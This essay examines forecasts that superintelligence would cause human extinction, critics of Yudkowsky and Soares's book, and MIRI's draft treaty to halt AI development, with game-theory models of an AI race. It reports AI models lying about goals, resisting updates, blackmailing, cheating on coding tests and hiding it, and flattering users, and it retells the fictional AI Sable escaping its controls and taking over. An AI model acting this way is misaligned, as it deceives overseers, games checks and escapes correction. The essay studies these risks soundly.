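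Jonas thought that with modern technology, some mistakes would be too large to correct. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate many errors, but a new technology can change the whole world before anyone understands its effects. He also thought that people may gamble with what is theirs, but never with humanity's existence. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of making everyone much better off and a 1% chance of killing them all. Jonas would refuse the gamble, while somebody comparing average benefits might accept it, depending on how bad they thought extinction was.

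He wanted people to use fear deliberately. He argued that they often discover what they value by imagining its loss, but that a distant catastrophe doesn't frighten anyone by itself, so they have a duty to picture it.

But fear can mislead people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people frightened by a vivid danger tend to neglect how unlikely it is. He also objected that precautionary rules often give no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A halt might delay cures for deadly diseases, or it might leave the field to a secret project run by careless people. If there is a plausible story of extinction for both halting and continuing, Jonas's rule can't be used to decide between them.

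Jonas could answer that most harms from caution, including delayed cures, fall well short of extinction. That answer works in some cases, but his rule still needs a minimum standard of evidence, because without one anybody could block any technology by describing a terrible enough outcome.

### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened catastrophism", 2002) that people facing a catastrophe usually know enough about it but don't believe what they know. In his view, as long as they see it as one possibility among several, they assume it won't happen. He concluded that they must treat the catastrophe as fated to avert it.

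In a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders, Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds. He dresses in mourning and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says "tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prediction will turn out false.

But if the flood is fated, the carpenter can't make the story false. Dupuy tried to solve this problem with an unusual account of time. He argued that people should treat the future as fixed while recognising that their own reaction to it helps bring it about. The future they picture must therefore still come about after they react to it, which makes it a fixed point like the ones above. If people prevented the catastrophe completely, it would no longer be part of that future, so Dupuy left it a small chance of happening by accident.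 His model was nuclear deterrence, in which the constant possibility of an accidental war helps keep both sides careful.

This makes the theory more consistent but gives up most of the fatalism. A catastrophe that probably won't happen, but could happen by accident, is an ordinary risk, and a forecaster can call it one. Similarly, in the numerical example, if warnings cause restraint, announcing certain doom makes doom less than certain, and the only announced probability that remains accurate after people respond to it is 0.545.

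The theory also has practical problems. Some people who believe they are doomed may give up, though experiments are needed to show how many. Others may realise that the prophet calls the catastrophe fated only to get them to prevent it, and discount the prophecy as an exaggeration.

A conditional warning avoids the contradiction, because someone can sincerely say both that superintelligence would kill everyone and that people are free not to build it. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) favour conditional forecasts for a different reason, which is that a single unconditional forecast can hide disagreement and "create false certainty". They propose a worldwide forecasting system that would record the assumptions behind each forecast.

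### The preparedness paradox

A warning that works may still damage the forecaster's reputation, because people tend to think a danger was exaggerated when precautions prevented the harm. This tendency is called the preparedness paradox. For example, people who live behind a levee that has held for decades may decide that their land doesn't flood and build more houses on it.

Jonas foresaw that people would mock forecasters of doom when things turned out less badly than predicted. He wrote that this would be very unjust, because the forecasters issue their warnings to prevent the disaster.

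The difficulty is that things also turn out well when the danger was never real. After a complete halt, nobody would die from superintelligence whether MIRI had been right or wrong:

P(survival | halt, MIRI right) = P(survival | halt, MIRI wrong) = 1

Leaving other dangers aside, survival after a halt would therefore not be evidence for or against MIRI's forecast. Someone who gave MIRI a 30% chance of being right before the halt should, without other evidence, still give it 30% after a century of safety. Survival alone would not justify concluding that MIRI had been wrong or that it had saved the world.

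Prediction markets, in which people bet on events such as elections, have a similar problem. If a market gives one candidate an 85% chance and the other wins, the market may have been wrong, or the forecast may have made the favourite's supporters complacent and the other side more determined. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that separating the two explanations would require knowing what would have happened without the forecast. Philosophers of science mostly stopped discussing such problems in the 1970s because they had decided the problems were minor or easy to avoid. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls that conclusion premature.

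Researchers can sometimes measure a belief's effect by changing the belief for some people and not for others. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had especially high potential, and then compared those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Researchers can make a similar comparison when only some places take precautions against a danger.

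Under a worldwide halt, nobody could test the forecast directly, because nobody would have built superintelligence. Researchers could still gather indirect evidence by studying whether weaker AI systems develop the dangerous goals that MIRI expects of stronger ones, and whether anyone learns to prevent this.

The paradox could also make a halt harder to maintain the longer it lasted. The halt MIRI wants could last for decades, and each safe year would make it look less necessary to people who had never seen the danger. Their governments would have to keep enforcing it, and keep giving up any wealth or cures that superintelligence might have produced, because of an argument that the halt prevented anyone from testing directly.

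## The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, with a long online supplement answering objections. The book spends little time on when superintelligence will arrive. It is about what would happen if somebody built one with anything like today's methods, and its reasoning has five steps:

1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't see or choose what a system will want.
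2. Training a system to succeed makes it behave as though it has goals.
3. Those goals will not be the ones its makers intended.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity, and everyone would die.
5. Nobody could correct the first serious failure, so there would be no second attempt.

A reader could find every step convincing and still stop well short of near-certainty. Somebody who thinks each step is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of doom at

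0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

To reach 95%, that reader would have to be about 99% sure of each step. An objection can therefore weaken the forecast by raising more than a little doubt about one step, even if it doesn't refute that step.

### Grown, with goals

Training a large language model produces billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and work out how the system will behave. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls such systems "grown, not crafted". It compares the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review for the website Lawfare.

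In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. If superintelligence is deadly however people make it, the opacity of today's systems adds little to the argument. She also thinks that growing AI might make it safer, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking.

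The supplement's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* replies that a system can imitate people without sharing their values. It says that a language model playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't turn into one, and that a model's friendly answers reveal little because its makers trained it until it gave them. That is a good reason to distrust what a chatbot says about itself, but it doesn't show that a model learns no human values from human writing. The authors concede that nobody knows what produces the friendly behaviour.

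Yudkowsky and Soares use "goal" to describe how a system behaves, without implying that it has emotions. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps because such moves win games, and they describe it as "wanting" to win. In their view, training any system to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense.

The book divides intelligence into prediction and steering. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical essay whose title abbreviates the book's, uses this division to argue that developers could make AI far better than people at prediction while giving it little drive to steer events, because much of AI's recent progress at steering came from deliberate efforts to produce it.

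Developers could perhaps build such an AI, but they are choosing to build goal-directed AI instead. Collier wrote in 2025 that AI systems still struggled to form goals and carry out long plans. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that companies will build goal-directed AI is therefore better supported than when the book came out.

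### The wrong goals

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues mainly by analogy with evolution that AI systems are likely to develop unintended goals. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people crave ice cream and Doritos and invented birth control. AI developers likewise reward helpful behaviour. They may get a system that pursues a different goal, one that coincided with helpfulness during training but later diverges from it.

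Several critics think this analogy makes AI training look worse than it is. Kraus notes that no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the system and make changes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of breeders, who select for traits they want. Evolution may also have done better than the birth-control example suggests. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that most people still want children, and that they generally want their own rather than those of a genetically superior sperm donor.

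That essay also appeals to experience with AI. Researchers who trained models to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, found that the models also followed programming instructions and instructions in other languages. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes current systems as "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest 12-year-old.

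*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that AI systems are helpful to most users most of the time. It argues that a system that deeply wanted to help would behave this way, but so would one with odd drives that usually led it to help. Only unusual situations would reveal the difference, and the book's supplement lists some worrying examples. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a fictional scenario devised by Anthropic, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions, although it readily describes such behaviour as harmful.

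Collier finds the motives in such cases less alien than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests. She says chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps them using the product. She adds that developers have largely fixed the open hostility of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage.

The record of Claude Opus 4 is less clear. The supplement quotes Anthropic's report that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare and difficult to provoke in the final version, which suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour. But those actions were still more common than in earlier models, and Anthropic had no results for the final version from the tests that exposed scheming in an early version.

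None of this settles whether the wrong goals would be deadly. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who argues that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse imperfect alignment, where an AI doesn't always try to do what its developer intended, with catastrophic misalignment, where it tries hard to disempower all of humanity whenever it gets the chance. Most incidents so far have been of the milder kind.

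Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's indifference to people would be enough to kill everyone. A future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to achieve some strange purpose, so they think an AI is as unlikely to create one by accident as people are to build every house with a prime number of stones by chance. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

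Much depends on the words "at all". An AI with a jumble of conflicting goals, some of them kind, might keep people alive if doing so took few of its resources. The essayist who quotes MacAskill guesses, "with very low confidence", that today's imperfect systems, if they became superintelligent, would leave humans a share of the future. This is the weakest point in the case for near-certainty, because nobody knows how such a system would resolve the conflicts among its goals.

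### Sable and the limits of intelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a battle between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. The AI could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology nobody has yet imagined.

Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that gets past its safety controls and steals a copy of itself, which it runs without supervision. It gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. It then invents microscopic self-copying factories, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes into space. The story shows how software could gradually gain physical power. The book's argument doesn't depend on this plot, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real superintelligence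 to find strategies that humans can't anticipate.

Some critics think the book relies too much on fiction. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* quotes a complaint by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, instead of giving the evidence readers would expect from the book's title.

Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes. AI companies could improve their security so that Sable couldn't steal a copy of itself, and laboratories could improve theirs. Cheap, fast AI models could continuously check a more powerful system's memory and messages for signs of plotting.

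Kraus also found parts of the story implausible. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics when he wrote, yet the team that built it does no real safety testing. The supplement itself describes Anthropic's tests for scheming, though it adds that other AI companies barely check. Nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. The authors respond to the idea that public alarm would lead to action in time by saying that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus thinks would take a whole book to assess.

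Another possible obstacle is that even a brilliant mind has to wait for physical experiments. The authors accept this up to a point. The supplement's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Engineering has similar delays. In an example from a discussion on Understanding AI, a million fast-thinking AIs design a new rocket, but somebody still has to build and test it.

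"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" responds that a clever enough AI could get by with fewer, faster experiments. It could get more out of existing data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct. The book cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, after improving their methods and equipment.

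The example shows that good methods can shorten a long project, though this one still took 13 years. Kraus accepts that an AI might greatly speed up research, but doubts that it could easily invent self-copying factories, especially if it were only moderately better than people. If the AI needed years, people would have more time to notice what it was doing. The authors' confidence is easier to justify for an almost godlike AI than for the first one that surpasses humans.

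The first such AI might also face rivals. Kraus points out that there could be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and that some of them might defend people. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* predicts that humanity with such help will be much harder to defeat than the humanity of 2025, but considers it a close call whether defences will improve fast enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these AIs on their side. In a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would negotiate a deal in which hardly any of them could gain more without another losing. Leaving the Earth and its sunlight to humans would mean giving up resources, so he argues that they would do better not to.

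That works only if none of the powerful AIs cares about people. Even one that did could demand human survival as part of its share. Rival AIs therefore offer real protection if developers can align at least some of them, but little if the same training flaw affects them all.

### Only one chance

The book repeats the claim from *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. It compares the task to three difficult kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can escalate faster than the reactor's operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker looking for a case its designers missed, and with superintelligence the attacker could be the AI itself.

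Yudkowsky adds the story of Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars. Its engineers could fix problems by sending software updates from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The means of correcting errors had failed, and the same could happen to any controls people kept over a superintelligence.

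Analogies can also suggest the opposite. Kraus observes that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would develop from mostly harmless chat assistants.

Most of the technical critics agree that there would be a first critical test, but they think people could learn much more beforehand than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who wrote that researchers will learn a lot about alignment "from experiments and trial and error". The commenter also quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it.

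*A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the supplement, replies that a safe test differs from the real situation because it is safe. Its example is a test of whether a co-worker called Bob would make a trustworthy dictator, in which he is first made the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. It adds that developers could trick an AI into thinking it was able to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that finds a real opportunity.

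Yudkowsky claims that tests on weaker AI won't teach people enough, not that they will teach nothing. One of his readers compares this to selling paintings to pay the rent, which works only if the sales cover it. Another reader objects that the essay never shows how much knowledge would carry over from weak systems to strong ones. That criticism is fair, because we can't work that out for AI from failed space missions.

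The answer may depend on how abruptly AI improves. Collier argues that near-certainty requires a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, each system will resemble the last, and developers will have more than one useful attempt. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would take almost no time to go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but it has been in that range for years. He told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

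Human evolution is the usual precedent for a sudden jump in AI abilities, since people pulled far ahead of chimpanzees after their brains had grown several times larger. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump had a special cause. When an animal dies, everything it has learned is lost. Humans began passing their knowledge on to their successors, and their abilities then rose quickly. AI developers already keep what a model learns in training, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

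Gradual progress could still end in an abrupt change of circumstances. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, which would give people a warning. But *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. Yudkowsky makes a similar point using the German invasion of France in 1940, when the German army crossed the border one battalion after another but France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

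The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have caught AI systems misbehaving while they could still study them, as Marks hoped. But no AI has yet been able to defeat humanity, so nobody has seen how one with that ability behaves.

### Asking AI to solve the problem

Kraus thinks perhaps the most important reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers work at ten times normal speed, doing 100,000 years of work in one year. Developers could start with an AI they trust on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, and have it build one they can trust on 24-month tasks. Each generation would only need to align a slightly more capable successor, so developers would not have to align a superintelligence directly.

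Anthropic researchers propose a related cycle in which they train a system, look for signs of misalignment, correct what they find and keep monitoring after release. They think a few rounds are fairly likely to produce a system with no remaining warning signs. Such a system might be safe, or it might have learned to hide the signs.

The book rejects the idea of handing the whole alignment problem to AI. An AI able to solve it would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", while a human-level one would fail, as humans have. The supplement adds that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. One reader of the optimistic essay cites an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't see the difference. An AI might make a bad alignment plan look convincing in a similar way.

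The optimists answer that no single AI has to be a genius. If developers have trained a system to follow instructions on year-long research tasks, it could well follow them on similar tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success but many ways to fail.

A reader commenting on the optimistic essay objects that the plan assumes a trustworthy AI from the start, when Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. The supplement describes a 2025 case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised after a user caught it cheating, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Software can check whether a model has tampered with a programming test, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or helps it escape oversight. The essay's author replies that people only have to align the first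 AI in the chain, which needn't be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. The plan therefore depends heavily on how well people can judge that first system's research.

### From five steps to near-certainty

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the argument for that figure had five equally likely steps, each would need a probability of about 99.9%. MIRI expresses less confidence, calling it "very likely" that a superintelligence would be goal-oriented and "very likely" that it would pursue the wrong goals. If "very likely" means 95%, the chance of both is about 90%, even before considering whether the AI would win.

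The authors mostly rely on a different kind of argument, in which many separate problems lead to the same end. Yudkowsky lists several of them. An AI may not want what its training rewarded, for instance, people can't foresee every option open to a superhuman planner, and events may move too fast for anyone to respond. On this view, it is survival that requires everything to go right. Suppose there are seven independent problems and people have a 50% chance of solving each. The chance of doom is then

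1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.992

This makes near-certainty much easier to reach only if the problems are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI that sincerely wanted to follow its developers' instructions would help them with most of the other problems, so solving one could lead to solving several more.

The book also compares its forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt or that a lottery ticket will lose. Nobody can say where each molecule will go or which number will win, but nearly all the possibilities lead to the same result. Likewise, the authors think nearly all the goals a superintelligence could have would lead to human extinction. But a lottery draws its numbers at random, whereas developers try to make AI helpful, however clumsily. So even if most possible goals are deadly, most of the goals an AI is likely to have may not be.

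A reader who defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives an example from arithmetic. The last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, must be 0 because one of those numbers is 10. People who see this can be certain of the answer, while others might think every digit is equally likely. The example is a good defence of confidence in general, but anyone can check the arithmetic in a minute, whereas people who have studied the argument about AI for years still disagree about it.

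One essay on the book concludes that its arguments are compatible with any probability of AI takeover between 10% and 90%. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* calls claims of more than 80% confidence about whether AIs would keep their promises to people hard to respect. Someone who is 99% sure of each of the first two steps in the book's argument and 80% sure of each of the other three would be about 50% sure of its conclusion. That is far from near-certainty but still an enormous risk. Kraus, who finds Yudkowsky's confidence premature, writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

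## The treaty, and what near-certainty adds to the case for it

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The paper bases its case for a halt on a 10% chance of extinction, although MIRI's leaders think the chance is far higher. It points out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent disasters that are far less likely and far smaller.

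Even if a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, a near-certain forecast can still strengthen the case. A country deciding whether to stop also has to consider what its rivals will do, and its decision depends heavily on how likely it thinks extinction is.

### Who would sign

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

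An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that runs the inspections. Each council member would have a veto. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have given other countries much more say, through a 15-member council that had ten elected seats and made most decisions by majority vote.

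Scher and colleagues don't expect any country to sign the treaty soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route in which the two countries first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

### Limits on computing power

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, or reliably predict before training a model what it will be able to do. The draft therefore limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

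| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Developers passed the treaty's upper limit long ago. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but could not make large changes to them.

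Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The H100 was one of the most common AI chips in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 16-chip limit is twice the one Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book.

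Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips from members.

At the monitored sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. They could also require connections between chips that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large one. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

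### The research ban

These limits would not work for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, training that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

which is too little to require approval.

The draft therefore restricts research into training general AI more efficiently, spreading training across many small sites, and making better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

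Inspectors could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They admit that a few people exploring a completely different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

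### Enforcement, withdrawal and an end

Members could act against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. They would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not keep any territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind countries outside the agreement.

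A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say it might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that the researchers' methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Any council member could veto a change to the agreement, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it was safe to resume AI development.

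### A two-country game

Suppose two equally capable countries each choose whether to halt or build. A mutual halt is worth 0 to each of them. Leading with safe superintelligence is worth +10, having the rival lead is worth −20, and extinction is worth −100. If both build, each is equally likely to lead. Let d be the chance of extinction if anyone builds. One country's average results are then:

It builds alone: 10(1 − d) − 100d = 10 − 110d

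Its rival builds alone: −20(1 − d) − 100d = −20 − 80d

Both build: −5(1 − d) − 100d = −5 − 95d

Breaking a mutual halt is worthwhile only if 10 − 110d is above 0, which means d must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If the rival is going to build anyway, building too always helps a little. The gain is 15(1 − d), the difference between the last two results.

| d | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build | Gain from joining a race | Halting is better if the rival's chance of building is below |
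|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −24 | −9.75 | 14.25 | Never better |
| 20% | −12 | −36 | −24 | 12 | 50% |
| 50% | −45 | −60 | −52.5 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 99% | −98.9 | −99.2 | −99.05 | 0.15 | 99.8% |

If building carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual halt to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The supplement's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* uses the same figure and accepts that some country might be reckless enough to build if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

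Above 9%, neither country wants to break a mutual halt, but each will still build if it is sure that the other will. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will not build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a "trust dilemma" and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The paper points out that states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

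The last column of the table shows how much trust each country needs. Let q be the chance that the rival builds. Halting saves a country 110d − 10 if the rival also halts, and costs it 15(1 − d) if the rival builds. Halting is therefore better when

(1 − q)(110d − 10) > 15q(1 − d)

At d = 20%, a country should halt only if it thinks the rival is more likely to halt than to build, but at d = 99%, it should halt even if it is 99% sure the rival will build.

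Near-certainty therefore removes most of the reason to join a race already under way, and all of it if building itself subtracts anything from the payoff. If it subtracts just 1 point, joining is no longer worthwhile once 15(1 − d) falls below 1, which happens when d is above about 93%.

### Different payoffs and beliefs

The 9% threshold comes from invented payoffs. If leading were worth 50 instead of 10, breaking a mutual halt would have the higher expected payoff whenever d was below 50/150, or 33%.

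The example also leaves out benefits that both countries would share, such as cures for diseases. Suppose safe superintelligence gives each country an extra 30 points, whoever leads. A country then gains by breaking a halt if d is below about 29%, and both countries prefer a race to a permanent halt if d is below 20%. At 99%, these changes don't affect whether a country should keep a mutual halt. People who disagree about what superintelligence would be worth can therefore agree on a halt if they all think doom is near-certain.

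Both governments have to believe the forecast, though. If one puts d at 50% and the other at 5%, the second has a reason to cheat unless the expected punishment is worth more than 4.5 points. The less convinced governments are of the danger, the more a halt depends on inspections and penalties.

A government might also think it would be more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes the chance of extinction is 30% if it leads and 50% if the rival does. If the rival is going to build anyway, joining the race gains the government 18.5 points, compared with 7.5 when both are equally dangerous. MIRI's forecast is meant to rule out this reasoning, because on that forecast nobody can build superintelligence safely with present methods.

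More detailed models support parts of this picture. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and asked how bad the catastrophe would have to be before two unequal countries stopped racing. The temptation to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may stop out of caution while the other races to overtake it. The game above leaves out this possibility because it treats the countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a halt are currently limited but improving. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

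Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can slow down while safety research catches up. In their main results, the companies race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either if it is moderate. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model is about pacing rather than a halt, but hidden progress would cause the same problem for a treaty.

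### Halting at lower probabilities

With the original payoffs, a 20% risk is enough to make a mutual halt worth keeping, provided each country trusts the other to stop. Each country gets 0 from the halt and −24 from a race.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Signatories can support the ban without holding any particular p(doom).

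Others have made similar arguments:

- *Book Review*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, changes the title's claim to "everyone (probably) dies" and still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise.
- *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* justifies its limits by saying that AI is at least as dangerous as nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics.
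- Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out* proposes a treaty under which countries would pause when government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a trigger like the one in the last proposal. Researchers may not recognise a dangerous system until somebody has trained it, and by then inspectors would have to control its use as well as further training. The number of chips to track is also growing. These are good reasons to prepare early, but someone who expects useful warning signs could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty, which would give up less if the danger turned out to be small.

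A fairly high estimate doesn't always lead people to support a halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. His company continues to build frontier AI, and in September 2026 he called for pacing AI development rather than halting it.

### Secret projects

Governments would find it hard to hide the largest data centres. The supplement's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* considers a secret diesel-powered site inside a mountain. Running 200,000 advanced chips there would take about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day.

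Smaller sites are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a centre with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. A site with 1,000 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, if 16 equally efficient chips take two years. Scher and colleagues reply that they set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. They also rely on informants, who could report cheating and receive asylum abroad.

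Members could demand an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but every council member would have to agree, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. By contrast, the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have removed the veto over punishing violators. Each country would still have its own satellites and spies, and blocking an inspection would make the other suspicious.

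The draft also assumes that models already in use can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true in August 2025, but AI agents have since become much better at long software tasks. If existing models can discover better training methods, inspectors will also have to monitor what people use them for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the agreement in July 2026 and still judged it technically sufficient "if implemented today", though that judgement looks less safe than it did in 2025.

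### Power, benefits and war

The agreement would let two governments decide which AI research the rest of the world could do, and would require officials to keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build an aligned superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

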